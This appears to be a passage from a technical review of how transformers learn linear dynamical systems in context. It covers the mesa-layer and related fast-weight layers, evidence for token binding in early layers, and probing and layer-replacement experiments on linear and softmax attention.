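A second problem appears when the layer forgets earlier pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the weight of all past pairs by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step, so that recent pairs count more. The recursion works only if the penalty shrinks by the same factor. With γ = 0.9, only about 0.5% of the penalty remains after 50 steps. If the keys have not varied in some direction in those steps, R has grown almost 200-fold in that direction. *MesaNet* lists this numerical instability as one of two shortcomings of the original layer, alongside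 the lack of parallel training.

### Relatives of the layer

The idea that a network can write a temporary weight matrix while it processes its input is much older than the transformer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work, in which a slow network, whose weights are fixed after training, programs the fast weights of a second network. One of his methods adds outer products of two vectors to the fast weights, as linear attention does with values and keys.

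In the example, simple addition makes linear attention return 8 for the key (1, 1), whose value is 3. Part of the excess comes from the pair whose key, (1, 0), overlaps with the query. Avoiding this interference requires keys at right angles to each other, and an n-dimensional space has room for only n such keys.

The same paper proposed a remedy, a layer now known as DeltaNet. Before it stores a new pair, DeltaNet retrieves the value that the current map gives for the new key, and corrects the map by a fraction of the difference:

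Φ(t) = Φ(t−1) + β (v − Φ(t−1) k) kᵀ.

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. It takes one gradient step on the squared error of the newest key-value pair. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes the key as the rule's input, the value as its target, and β, which the network generates for each token, as its learning rate.

DeltaNet's formula differs from the mesa-layer's recursion only in the last factor, which is β k instead of the gain g. If β is chosen so that each step fits the newest pair exactly, the map in the example is (2, 0) after the first pair and (2.5, 0.5) after the second. It now gives the correct value, 3, for (1, 1), but its value for (1, 0) has changed from the correct 2 to 2.5. Each further pass through both pairs halves this error. With λ = 100, the mesa-layer gets within 1% of both values after a single pass. Its gain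 for the second key is about (0.01, 0.98), so nearly the whole correction goes into the second coordinate, about which the first pair contained no information.

*MesaNet* also discusses Longhorn, a layer that lies between the two. It finds an exact minimum, but only of the error on the newest pair plus the distance from the previous map. The table gives its simplest form.

| Layer | What it does at each position | What it adds to the map for a new pair |
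|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | One gradient step from zero on the error over all pairs | v kᵀ |
| DeltaNet | One gradient step from the previous map on the newest pair | β (v − Φ k) kᵀ |
| Longhorn | Exact minimum for the newest pair, staying close to the previous map | β (v − Φ k) kᵀ / (1 + β ‖k‖²) |
| Mesa-layer | Exact minimum for all pairs, with a penalty | (v − Φ k) gᵀ |

*Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) arranges linear attention, DeltaNet and the mesa-layer in the same way. *Test-time regression* (2025) extends the scheme to softmax attention, which it treats as regression that fits a constant near the query instead of a linear map.

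The layer most similar to the mesa-layer is the intention layer of Garnelo and Czarnecki, which appeared four months earlier and uses the same closed formula. Their aim was to find out whether there are useful functions of keys, values and queries that attention cannot compute efficiently, rather than to explain trained transformers. They gave regularized least squares as an example and proved that a transformer cannot represent it exactly. When they trained attention models to recover a linear map from ten pairs, the width the models needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the data.

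They also estimated that gradient descent would need about 24 layers for a problem with 1,000 dimensions and a condition number of 10. That estimate assumes plain gradient steps. Chebyshev iteration would need about nine layers, so the case for an exact layer is weaker if trained transformers learn accelerated methods.

The intention layer has no causal mask, so it fits one map to all the pairs and applies it to every query, which takes only one inversion. In the timing tests of Garnelo and Czarnecki, it was between one and four times slower than attention. The mesa-layer needs the recursion because it has to solve a separate problem at each position.

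Results on images suggest that an exact solver helps more on some tasks than on others. When classifying images from five examples per class, the intention layer reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for attention. When finding the odd one out among ten images, a four-layer model with intention layers reached 95.1%, compared with 95.3% for an ordinary four-layer transformer.

### What "exact" covers

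The mesa-layer finds the exact minimum for the keys, values and penalty it receives. Whether this minimum is useful for predicting the next item depends on the rest of the network.

A single mesa-layer that receives plain observations solves the wrong problem exactly. The key and the value at position i are both linear functions of the same observation, s(i), so if the key matrix is invertible, one fixed map turns every key into its value, whatever W is. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the head computes this same map in every sequence, and the map contains no information about which observation follows which. The layer becomes useful only after token binding has put s(i−1) and s(i) in the same token. For the two harder tasks, the inputs must be prepared further.

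The network also sets the penalty in the least-squares problem. As von Oswald and colleagues note, regularized least squares gives the most probable W if the entries of W are Gaussian with mean zero. The right λ is then the variance of the entries divided by the variance of the noise. In the basic task the entries have variance 0.1, so noise with variance 0.01 would require a λ of about 10. A trained head uses the same λ for all sequences and cannot adapt it to noisier ones. Even with the best λ, the solver does not use the fact that W is orthogonal.

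The mesa-layer's designers built in the method for solving a regression problem, and training determines which problem the layer solves. In an ordinary transformer, training would have to determine both.

### Using the layer as a test

Von Oswald and colleagues intended the layer partly as a better component for sequence models. It adds only one parameter per head to linear attention, and its vectors have defined roles, so a researcher who inspects a trained head knows that it fits the values to the keys.

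The group also used the mesa-layer to test their theory, which implies that one exact layer should be able to replace every layer of an ordinary transformer after the first. The first layer is still needed to form the pairs. The resulting hybrid model has one softmax attention layer followed by one mesa-layer. Models built entirely from mesa-layers generally did worse than the hybrid.

The hybrid had the lowest error of all the models on the synthetic tasks. If deep transformers had predicted clearly better than the hybrid, that would have counted against the theory, because they would have had to use something other than regularized least squares, such as the fact that W is orthogonal.

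This success is weaker evidence than a failure would have been. The group generated the data with linear rules, or with rules that become linear after a suitable transformation, so a layer with a built-in least-squares solver should do well whatever the ordinary layers compute. The hybrid would also outperform a transformer that used an inferior method. And because the group trained the hybrid from scratch, the result does not show that the first layer of an ordinary transformer prepares the inputs a solver needs. Attaching a mesa-layer to the first layer of an already trained transformer would test this more directly.

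## What do the early layers of trained models prepare?

The two constructions and the mesa-layer all need tokens that each hold neighboring observations, but an ordinary transformer receives one observation per token. If trained transformers solve least-squares problems, their early layers must first combine these observations into pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues looked for this step, called token binding, with several kinds of measurement.

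### Why a pair has to share a position

With its index shifted by one, the in-context objective is a sum of terms ‖s(i) − Φ s(i−1)‖² plus the penalty. Each term uses two neighboring observations, the earlier as input and the later as target, so a position that holds both holds one complete training example.

Without binding, a linear attention head has the same problem as the single mesa-layer in the previous section. It can multiply each observation only by itself, so its sum of products does not depend on the order of the observations.

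### Evidence from the basic task

The main model is a softmax transformer with seven layers and four heads per layer. It maps each observation of ten numbers to a running vector of 40 numbers, just enough for the four slots of the preconditioning construction. In the first layer, the queries and keys also include positional encodings, vectors that identify each position, so a head can select a position by its distance. Von Oswald and colleagues averaged their numerical results over five random seeds and ran the same checks on the two-layer hybrid model.

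Averaged over 2,048 sequences, the first layer's heads put almost all their attention weight on the current and previous positions. Softmax weights are never negative, so an average near zero at other positions means that the weight there is near zero in practically every sequence. The heads therefore evidently select by position, whatever the observations are. However, an attention map doesn't show what a head writes.

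The group trained linear probes on the output of the first layer at position 50. A probe recovered observation 49 almost perfectly, and the error rose quickly for observations further back. The probe could not have computed observation 49 from observation 50. Apart from noise, s(49) is s(50) multiplied by the inverse of W, which is different in every sequence, and the probe uses the same decoder for all sequences. Attention must have carried the earlier observation to position 50.

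The third check computed the gradient of the first layer's output with respect to each observation read so far. The gradient directly measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that observation, whereas a probe measures only what a decoder can recover. In the trained softmax model, the output was sensitive mainly to the current and previous observations.

None of this establishes that later layers use the copied observation. The direct test would be an ablation: disabling the copying heads and measuring how much the predictions worsen. Von Oswald and colleagues don't report one for these heads, but another of their experiments gives indirect evidence. After training, they gave the model regression examples in the form x(1), y(1), x(2), y(2), .... Each x belongs only with the y after it, but a layer that binds by position also pairs each y with the unrelated x that follows.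 With N examples, this adds N − 1 false pairs. The model's error rose briefly before it fell, and so did the error of ordinary least squares fitted to the same mixture of true and false pairs. When they inserted a specially trained separator token after each example, the model's error dropped considerably.

In models built entirely from mesa-layers, both the probes and the gradients still showed some binding of earlier observations in the first layer, but it was weaker. A mesa-layer lacks the softmax that makes near-exact copying easy, which may be one reason the hybrid generally did better.

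### When part of the state is hidden

In the partially observed task, with a hidden state h(t) of n_h = 15 numbers and observations of n_s = 5, a usable training example needs stacked observations. To work out how many, von Oswald and colleagues write the last k observations as one vector:

z(t) = [ s(t−k+1), …, s(t) ].

Without noise, every observation in the stack is a linear function of the hidden state at the start of the stack. With O as the matrix whose blocks of rows are C, CW, …, CWᵏ⁻¹, we get

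z(t) = O h(t−k+1) and z(t+1) = O W h(t−k+1).

A linear rule z(t+1) = Φ z(t) holds for every hidden state if Φ O = O W. The matrix O has k·n_s rows and n_h columns. If k·n_s is at least n_h, the columns of O are generally linearly independent, so its pseudoinverse O⁺ satisfies O⁺O = I, and Φ = O W O⁺ solves the equation. If O has fewer rows than columns, some different hidden states produce the same stack, and in general no such Φ exists. For n_s = 5 and n_h = 15, the smallest k that works is 3.

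Suppose a point moves around a circle by 60 degrees per step, and we see only its horizontal coordinate. The observations are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, and then they repeat. The value −0.5 occurs twice per cycle, followed once by −1 and once by 0.5, so determining the next observation requires both the current and the previous one, through the rule s(t+1) = s(t) − s(t−1). Least squares can find the coefficients 1 and −1 without estimating the hidden coordinate.

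Gathering the observations is a separate job from combining them. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) point out that a single softmax head cannot on its own represent rules whose coefficients have mixed signs, as in this example, because its weights are all positive. In nonlinear systems with hidden variables, they found that attention acts as an adaptive form of delay embedding, the classical technique of reconstructing a system's state from delayed measurements. Takens' theorem gives conditions under which this works. Stacking is therefore useful for prediction whether or not the next step is a linear regression.

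The trained models kept a longer memory in this task. At position 50, probes on the first layer's output recovered observations 46 to 49 with low error, which makes five observations including the current one. A training example with k = 3 needs only four, the three inputs and the target that follows them.

Noise is a good reason to stack more than the minimum number of observations. Three observations supply 15 equations for the 15 unknown numbers of the hidden state, so any error in the observations carries over into the estimate. Five observations supply 25 equations, so some of the errors cancel. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise the most likely next observation is still a linear function of the stack, so least squares still applies. But with a longer stack, the model has to estimate more coefficients from at most 50 observations. The map from the stack to the next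 observation has 75 coefficients for k = 3 and 125 for k = 5.

The network's width also limits how much it can store about earlier observations. The group trained models with running vectors of between 5 and 80 numbers, and the probes recovered earlier observations more clearly and reliably in the wider ones. A vector of five numbers has room for only one full observation. But the theory doesn't require full copies, and when space is short, a linear summary of many past observations may be more useful than exact copies of the last few.

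When the group later probed these models for preconditioned inputs, they used stacks of five observations. The first layer was also found to hold five, but a complete training example for k = 5 takes six because the target follows the five inputs. The first-layer probes therefore support k = 4 more directly, unless a later layer copies one more observation.

A model could also handle hidden states with a Kalman filter, the standard method for linear systems with known parameters, which keeps a running estimate of the hidden state and corrects it with each observation. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) describes a 32-layer transformer that predicts the outputs of linear systems. Its predictions were closest to those of stochastic gradient descent when the context was short, and moved toward those of a Kalman filter as the context grew. The task of von Oswald and colleagues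 is harder because W and C are unknown. Kalman filtering is difficult to distinguish from regression on stacked observations by accuracy alone. Once the filter has settled, its prediction is also a fixed linear function of past observations, so regression on a long enough stack can approximate it.

### When the rule is nonlinear

In the nonlinear task, the fixed function g acts on each observation before W does, so a suitable training example has g(s(i−1)) as its input and s(i) as its target. The MLPs are the natural place for the network to store an approximation of g.

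Von Oswald and colleagues trained probes to read g(s) from MLP outputs at different depths. After training, a linear probe could recover the features of both the current and the preceding observation from the early layers at position t. The model doesn't have to reproduce g exactly, because least squares without a penalty makes the same predictions from any invertible linear transformation of the features. The probe needs a baseline, because part of g(s) is a linear function of s and a probe could read that part from the plain observation. The probes became more accurate over the course of training, especially in the early layers, which is more informative than their accuracy after training alone.

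Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, independently studied a similar problem and traced the order of the steps. In their task, each observation consists of 20 numbers and depends on the three observations before it. A fixed neural network turns these three into features, and a linear map, new in every sequence, turns the features into the next observation. With the weights they set by hand for this task, the transformer copies twice. It first collects the earlier observations so that the network can compute the features, and then places the previous position's features beside the current observation to form the training pair.

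They probed one trained 12-layer model and found both kinds of copying. The previous observation appeared at layer 3 and the one before it at layer 4, and the features became clearer between layers 4 and 6. The model then copied the features from the position just before, but not from any position further back. This order matches their construction, but the copying starts later than in the construction, which puts it in the first layer. Token binding in a deep model can evidently happen over several layers.

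Guo and colleagues also tested the later layers of a model trained on explicit input-target pairs. They cut the model after layer 4 and gave the upper part plain linear regression problems through a newly trained one-layer transformer. The upper part solved them almost optimally, whereas a one-layer transformer alone did no better than a trivial guess. This supports the claim that early layers prepare the data and later layers do the regression, and it is stronger evidence than a probe, but it doesn't identify the regression method.

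### The same first step in other algorithms

Token binding was already known from research on language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a two-layer mechanism that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies A into B's position. In the second layer, an induction head at the second A attends to the position with that copy and raises the probability of B as the next token. The copying is necessary because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B's position and the second A initially share no information.

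For induction heads, researchers have run the ablations that are missing for the least-squares models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) identifies three previous-token heads in the first layer of a model and shows that each was enough to raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance accuracy. Because of this redundancy, disabling a single copying head may have little effect even if later layers depend on the copies.

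Von Oswald and colleagues note that their binding layer is exactly the first half of an induction head. The second halves are also closely related. For continuous observations, an induction head predicts

Σ s(i) softmax( β s(i−1)ᵀ s(t) ), with the sum over i from 2 to t,

where a large β concentrates the weight on the best match. The one-step construction with Φ₀ = 0 predicts

η Σ s(i) [ s(i−1)ᵀ s(t) ].

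Both use the same keys, values and query and differ only in the softmax and the scaling, so we cannot determine from the pairs alone which one a model computes.

The longer memory in the partially observed task has the same limitation. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of five symbols in which each symbol's probabilities depend on the previous two symbols. One first-layer head copied the previous symbol, and another copied the symbol before that. The second layer compared the current context with earlier ones and averaged the symbols that had followed them, giving more weight to closer matches. The first layer stacks observations as the hidden-state theory requires, but the model uses the stacks to find similar contexts instead of fitting a linear map.

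Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that one architecture learned two different algorithms, and that in both the first layer attended to the previous state and copied it. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of random rules, each giving the probabilities of moving between ten states. With more than about 94 rules, the model developed an induction head, which also worked on new rules. With fewer, it memorized the rules, and its second layer averaged information from all the pairs of consecutive states to identify which rule had produced the sequence. When the researchers transplanted this average from one sequence into another, the model predicted according to the first sequence's rule.

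The basic task of von Oswald and colleagues rules out memorization, because W is new in every sequence, but not matching. Nearly any method that does better than always predicting zero has to use which observation followed which, so several hypotheses would have predicted the binding that was found. The tests that favor least squares over the alternatives concern the later layers, where the preconditioning construction predicts that preconditioned inputs will appear and an induction head would retrieve the nearest match.

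## What do the later layers of trained linear-attention models compute?

Once the early layers have paired neighboring observations, the later layers could run a least-squares solver or some other algorithm on the pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also studied the later layers separately. They built some models from linear attention alone and gave them tokens that already contained neighboring observations, so no layer had to copy anything.

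The architecture alone rules out some rival explanations. Without a softmax, a layer cannot put nearly all its weight on the best match, as an induction head does. Without layer normalization, these models also cannot use the division method that Hagiwara built from it. Each layer can only multiply and add, apart from a cap on the size of activations that the group added to stabilize training.

The group's tests differ in strength. A probe shows that a quantity can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. An algorithm that makes the same errors as the model matches its behavior but may work differently. The most demanding tests replace or remove parts of the model and check whether it still predicts as well.

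### One layer takes one gradient step

The smallest model is a single linear attention layer with two heads. Its tokens have the three slots of the one-step construction, with zeros in the prediction slot. After training, the products of its weight matrices consisted mainly of blocks close to zero or to a multiple of the identity. A layer with such blocks can form only four sums from its pairs,

Σ s(i) s(i)ᵀ, Σ s(i−1) s(i)ᵀ, Σ s(i) s(i−1)ᵀ and Σ s(i−1) s(i−1)ᵀ,

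and apply each of them to s(t) or s(t−1). This makes eight terms, each with its own coefficient. Two heads are enough to set the coefficients independently, and the group found that adding more heads did not help.

Only one term, Σ s(i) s(i−1)ᵀ applied to s(t), had a large coefficient. This term is a gradient step starting from the zero map. Its coefficient had a magnitude of about 0.033 in all five training runs, and no other coefficient exceeded 0.0063. A second term, Σ s(i−1) s(i−1)ᵀ applied to s(t), also belongs to a gradient step if the initial guess Φ₀ is a multiple of the identity. The table shows the loss, averaged over the five runs, after the group removed terms from the trained layers.

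| Predictor | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Trained layer | 0.893 |
| One gradient step from zero, with a tuned learning rate | 0.910 |
| Trained layer with only the two gradient terms | 0.912 |
| Trained layer without the two gradient terms | 1.738 |

Removing the gradient terms nearly doubles the loss, while removing all the others raises it by about 2%.

The group also read the multipliers off a trained layer and used them to build a layer with exact multiples of the identity. They then repeated the training from the same initial weights. During this second run, they averaged the weight products of the layer being trained with those of the constructed layer and tested the result. By the end of training, the averaged layer predicted as well as the trained one. This would probably not have happened if the two layers worked in different ways.

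By removing or replacing parts, these tests identify the layer's computation almost completely. But of the eight terms the architecture allows, only the main gradient term helps much in predicting the next observation. For example, Σ s(i−1) s(i)ᵀ applied to s(t) runs the rule backward and points toward s(t−1). The results therefore don't show whether training would lead to gradient descent if another good method were also available.

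One gradient step also predicts poorly here. Without noise, it predicts η W G s(t), which is accurate only if ηG is close to the identity. The Gram matrix G grows with every pair while η stays fixed, so the prediction is too small early in the sequence and too large later. The trained layer's error therefore fell at first and then rose again, while a single mesa-layer did far better. Even at the context length that suits η best, the gradient step has more than a third of the squared error of always predicting zero, according to a calculation for noise-free sequences.

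*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves a lower bound on the error of a single linear attention layer, which suggests that one layer cannot learn linear dynamical systems in context. It also proves that logarithmic depth is enough for the error to fall quickly as the context grows. Both results concern what suitable weights can achieve, so they don't show whether training finds a good multi-layer solution.

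### Sixteen numbers per head

The larger model has six linear attention layers with four heads each. Each token has four slots of ten numbers each, [0, s(t), s(t), s(t−1)]. The first slot is for the prediction, and the second holds a working copy of the current observation, which the layers can change without losing the original pair in the last two slots.

Each head has four weight matrices with 800 entries each, or 3,200 numbers. After training, the weight products again showed clear blocks. The group replaced each block with an exact multiple of the identity or with zeros, which reduced the description of a head to 16 numbers and that of the whole model from 76,800 numbers to 384. Part of this reduction is automatic, because only the products affect the head's output and a quarter of the degrees of freedom in the 3,200 numbers don't change them.

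The compressed model reproduced the trained model's loss almost perfectly, and so did a model that averaged the two sets of weights. For this experiment the group gave the heads keys of 40 numbers instead of 20, because the compressed products are hard to factor into narrower matrices. Complete replacement is the harder test because averaging halves every difference between the compressed and trained weights, which leaves only a quarter of the added loss if the loss grows with the square of the difference.

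The result rules out methods that treat some directions of the data differently from others, such as a lookup among matrices stored in the weights. It gives less evidence about which method the model does use. Rotating all observations of all sequences in the same way leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged, so we would expect almost any good method for this task to use blocks proportional to the identity, whether or not it solves a least-squares problem.

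*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that each layer of a linear transformer maintains a weight vector for an implicit regression problem and can be read as a variant of preconditioned gradient descent. This is true of any linear transformer, whatever its training, so calling the method preconditioned gradient descent doesn't narrow it down much. Training determines the variant. In models trained on data with varying amounts of noise, it included momentum and a rescaling that depended on the noise level.

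Describing each of the 24 heads with sixteen numbers still doesn't yield a readable algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues call their expression "convoluted" and concede that it is difficult to interpret as an optimizer, so they turned to probes.

### What the probes can read

The group trained a separate linear decoder for each layer and context length. One set of decoders decoded the next observation, s(t+1), and the other decoded the preconditioned input, A⁻¹ s(t). Both sets became more accurate from layer to layer and with longer contexts.

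Because W differs between sequences, a fixed decoder that reads just s(t−1) and s(t) can remove at most about 1% of the squared error in predicting s(t+1). To do much better, the decoder needs activations in which the model has already combined s(t) with information about W. The probe therefore rules out any method that leaves the whole prediction to the last layer.

The second probe has a less obvious limitation, which is that its target only approximates A⁻¹ s(t). In the current version of the paper, the group computed this target with six steps of Chebyshev iteration. Six steps leave at most 4% of the initial error if the condition number is 10, but can leave 55% if it is 100. On poorly conditioned sequences, the probe therefore measures agreement with an iterative solver that has not converged, which is the kind of solver the group expected to find. That is a reasonable target for a six-layer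 model, which could hardly get closer to the exact solution, but a good score does not mean that the activations approach that solution.

In the 2023 version of the paper, the group used the exact inverse, discarded sequences with unusually large targets (up to 5% of the total), and chose λ by hand to make the probing error small. A small λ makes the target easy to read from s(t) alone, so the evidence is the improvement across layers.

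Even this improvement fits several algorithms. Any iterative solver for A x = s(t) would produce it, whether or not it used Chebyshev's coefficients. In the basic task, so would gradient steps on the map, without any deliberate preconditioning. A model that takes such steps in every layer has to store, in each token, the map's remaining error on that token's own pair. After one step from zero, this error is

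s(t) − η Σ s(i) s(i−1)ᵀ s(t−1).

Without noise, each state is W times the previous one. Because W is orthogonal, it preserves dot products, so s(i−1)ᵀ s(t−1) equals s(i)ᵀ s(t). The stored error is then s(t) − η Σ s(i) s(i)ᵀ s(t), where the sum is the Gram matrix, shifted by one observation, multiplied by s(t). A decoder given both this error and s(t) can approximate A⁻¹ s(t) better than one given only s(t), so rising accuracy on the second probe is weak evidence for the preconditioning construction in particular.

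### Why the prediction appears early

If the model followed the strict preconditioning construction, the probe for s(t+1) would stay near its 1% baseline until the last layer. But in the six-layer model, it improved gradually across layers. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the trained model uses a hybrid algorithm that reduces the in-context objective layer by layer while also improving the conditioning of the problem.

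The four slots make such a combination easy. Write p for the prediction slot and r for the working copy, so that p starts at zero and r at s(t). As before, the columns of X are the past inputs and those of Y their successors. If we leave the penalty aside, every layer can perform

p ← p + α Y Xᵀ r

r ← r − α X Xᵀ r.

Each line needs only one head. Both heads use the previous observations as keys and r as the query. The values are the successors for the first line and the previous observations for the second. Keys and values never change, so the causal mask causes no bias. After k layers, p equals the prediction after k full gradient steps on the map. With a suitable α for each layer, the final error is as small as that of Chebyshev iteration.

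With a small constant α, a probe for the next observation would improve at every layer, even though the model only changes its query and adds up partial predictions. The division into layers that prepare and a layer that solves is therefore specific to one construction, since the same calculation can be spread evenly over the stack.

A model can also change the stored inputs. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, found this in linear-attention models that they trained to fill in a missing block of a matrix. In regression terms, the model sees inputs x(i) with targets y(i) and has to predict the target of a query q. All examples are visible at once, without a causal mask. The researchers removed heads and simplified the weights while they monitored the loss. One head per layer turned out to be enough, and three numbers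 described it. Each layer makes the following changes, with coefficients b and c:

- It adds c Σ y(i) x(i)ᵀ q to the prediction.
- It subtracts c G q from the query.
- It subtracts b G x(i) from each input x(i), and b Σ y(j) x(j)ᵀ x(i), with the sum over all examples j, from the matching target y(i).

The first two changes are the same as those to p and r above, with c in place of α. The third shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most and adjusts the targets to match. Each layer therefore works toward the solution and also gives the next layer a better-conditioned problem with the same solution. Lutz and colleagues note that the rule is the curvature correction from the 2022 study by von Oswald's group, extended to targets with several entries. They also compared the rule with the trained model layer by layer, and the mean squared difference in activations never exceeded about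 0.0005. This only shows that the behavior matches, but it covers all the intermediate values as well as the output, so it identifies the algorithm much more closely than a probe could.

Improving the inputs makes each step more effective than the last. If all eigenvalues of the Gram matrix lie between 0.1 and 1, three such layers with well-chosen coefficients leave less than 7% of the initial error, whereas three Chebyshev steps can leave 27%. Lutz and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the condition number, and they relate the rule to the Newton–Schulz method for inverting matrices. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) also compares the layers of trained transformers with the steps of a Newton method, after retraining the output decoder for every layer.

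Newton-type methods are thus serious alternatives to Chebyshev iteration, at least when the model sees all the examples at once. They are somewhat less appealing under a causal mask, because the token at position i can adjust its input using only the pairs up to i. A later position would then receive inputs adjusted by different amounts, and none of those adjustments would be quite right for its own problem.

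### As accurate as the same number of solver steps

Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the errors of k-layer linear-attention models with those of the preconditioning construction after k steps. They chose the construction's coefficients to give the best predictions rather than to imitate the transformer, and the errors matched closely.

This comparison rules out methods that are clearly slower or faster on this data. A stack of causal gradient steps, with the bias that Ding and colleagues described, should have fallen behind the tuned solver as the context grew, and a full Newton-type method could have outperformed it. The test is less sensitive where noise or a short context limits every method. The agreement may also have arisen simply because base optimization and the tuning of the solver both pushed toward the lowest error that k layers could reach.

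The order in which the model does the computation can't be determined from the errors. The strict construction predicts only at the end, while a model that updates p and r together predicts throughout, but both can finish with practically the same accuracy. The first probe's gradual improvement suggests that the six-layer model updates p and r together, but neither test shows exactly how the 24 heads divide the computation.

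The six-layer model performed almost as well as a single mesa-layer. An approximate solver should leave such a gap, but many other imperfect methods would too, so the gap only weakly supports the theory.

### A sharper division in another model

The 2023 version of the paper includes a model that is closer to the strict construction. A learned embedding and one softmax layer turn plain observations into pairs, which then pass through six linear attention layers. The probe for the preconditioned input improved steadily until the last layer, where it got worse and the probe for the next observation abruptly improved. The group attributes this to the last layer using the preconditioned input to compute the prediction.

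To test whether the decoded vectors were good enough to make predictions, the researchers took the vector that the second probe had read from each layer's activations and applied Y Xᵀ to it, the step the construction assigns to the last layer. The resulting predictions were better than those of one gradient step. They improved through the layers and got worse at the last one, as the probe's own performance had. This makes the probe more convincing, because it shows that the decoded vector contains the information a solver would need. The evidence is still correlational, because the researchers performed the final step themselves and did not show that the network performs it on the same vector.

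The two models use the same kind of attention, but one seems to have learned a gradual algorithm and the other something close to a two-stage algorithm. They also differ in input format, embedding and the cap on activations, and the group did not test which difference was responsible.

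## Do standard softmax transformers do the same?

A standard transformer applies a softmax in every attention layer, reads plain observations through a learned embedding, and has MLPs and normalization. Von Oswald and colleagues trained seven-layer models of this kind on all three synthetic tasks. Their Methods section describes blocks with MLPs and normalization, but their tables of settings list MLPs only for the nonlinear task. In the 2023 version of the paper, adding MLPs and normalization to the models for the basic task gave qualitatively similar results.

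Softmax transformers are harder to interpret than the linear ones. Their weight products still show some diagonal structure, but the group suspected that the embedding makes it too unclear which part of a vector holds which observation. They therefore relied on probes, error curves and an experiment in which they replaced layers.

### Probes and error curves

On all three tasks, linear probes for the next observation and for the preconditioned input became more accurate with depth. In the 2023 version's results for the basic task, the probe for the preconditioned input improved gradually through the early layers, while the probe for the next observation improved sharply at the last layer, as expected from the preconditioning construction. The limits of probing described in the previous section apply here too.

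The group also compared the transformer's error at each context length with that of a hand-built control, which preconditions the problem with six steps of Chebyshev iteration and then takes one gradient step. As with the linear models, the researchers tuned the control's coefficients for accuracy, not for agreement with the transformer. The two error curves were very similar on the partially observed task and almost identical on the nonlinear one.

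On these two tasks the control has a considerable advantage, because it receives the right features. It gets stacks of five observations for the partially observed task and g(s) for the nonlinear task, where g is the same function that generated the data. The transformer has to learn to build these features from plain observations. Its similar error suggests that it does this well, but a transformer with slightly worse features and a slightly better solver than the control could reach the same error.

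The control can also use all seven steps for the regression, while the transformer needs its first layer for token binding. One step makes little difference at this stage. With a condition number of 10, for example, a sixth Chebyshev step only reduces the remaining error from 8% to 4%. The comparison therefore cannot determine how many steps the transformer takes.

Other methods remain possible, especially on the partially observed task. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* trained a transformer to output the hidden state from single-number measurements, which shows that such a network can also work by estimating the state.

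The two-layer hybrid model was the most accurate on the synthetic tasks. On the basic task, it beat the seven-layer softmax model only slightly, but with 25,600 attention weights instead of 89,600. One exact solver thus does a little better than the six softmax layers it replaces, as we would expect if those layers approximate the same solution.

### Replacing softmax layers with linear ones

The constructions use linear attention, so they can describe a softmax model only if its later layers behave almost linearly. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this directly:

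1. They trained a softmax transformer and recorded what went into and came out of one of its attention layers on new sequences.
2. They trained a single linear attention layer to produce the same outputs from the same inputs.
3. They put the linear layer in place of the softmax layer, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured the prediction error on test sequences.

They repeated this for each layer, in models trained on observations of dimension 4, 6, 10, 20, 40 and 60. The context length was four times the dimension, so it ranged from 16 to 240. Replacing the first layer raised the error substantially. The later layers became closer to linear as the dimension grew, until replacing one hardly raised the error.

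The first layer is harder to replace with a linear one, which fits its role in token binding, since near-exact copying is much easier with a softmax. In a smaller model with two single-head layers, the weights of a linear replacement also looked much like those of the softmax layer it imitated.

This is stronger evidence than a probe would give, because the rest of the network has to work with the replacement's output. But only one layer was replaced at a time, and small errors could add up if all the later layers were made linear at once. A nearly linear layer also may not be part of a least-squares solver, since linear attention can compute many other things.

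### Why softmax can behave linearly

When scores are small, softmax is close to linear because eᵃ is approximately 1 + a. If a(i) is the score of position i and ā is the average score, a head that sees t positions outputs approximately

(1/t) Σ v(i) + (1/t) Σ v(i) (a(i) − ā).

The first term is the average of all values, which is of little use for regression. The second term is linear attention with centered scores, divided by the context length.

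Two heads can remove the average if their scores have opposite signs and the layer subtracts one output from the other, because the first terms then cancel and the second terms add up. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training produces this arrangement in single softmax layers trained on 40 labelled examples with five-dimensional inputs. In the two-head layer, one head learned to multiply the dot products of inputs by about 0.13 and the other by about −0.13, with output weights of about 3.5 and −3.5. Together they approximate a gradient step on the average error, with a learning rate of 2 × 3.5 × 0.13, or about 0.9.

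With only one head, the layer learned a larger multiplier, about 0.52, and predicted with a similarity-weighted average of the targets, a soft form of retrieval. Its error was higher. Adding a second head changed the algorithm that training found, but more than two heads gave practically the same predictor as two. The main models of von Oswald and colleagues have four heads per layer, enough to form such pairs. In the basic task, a single head might also be enough, because the rotated observations largely cancel when averaged.

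Softmax has the advantage of dividing by the context length, t. The single linear attention layer in the previous section used a fixed learning rate, so its predictions became too large as pairs accumulated. He and colleagues found that their softmax layers kept improving on sequences longer than those in training, whereas linear attention needs an explicit correction for length. This division also makes a softmax layer harder to imitate with a linear replacement, which does not divide by t.

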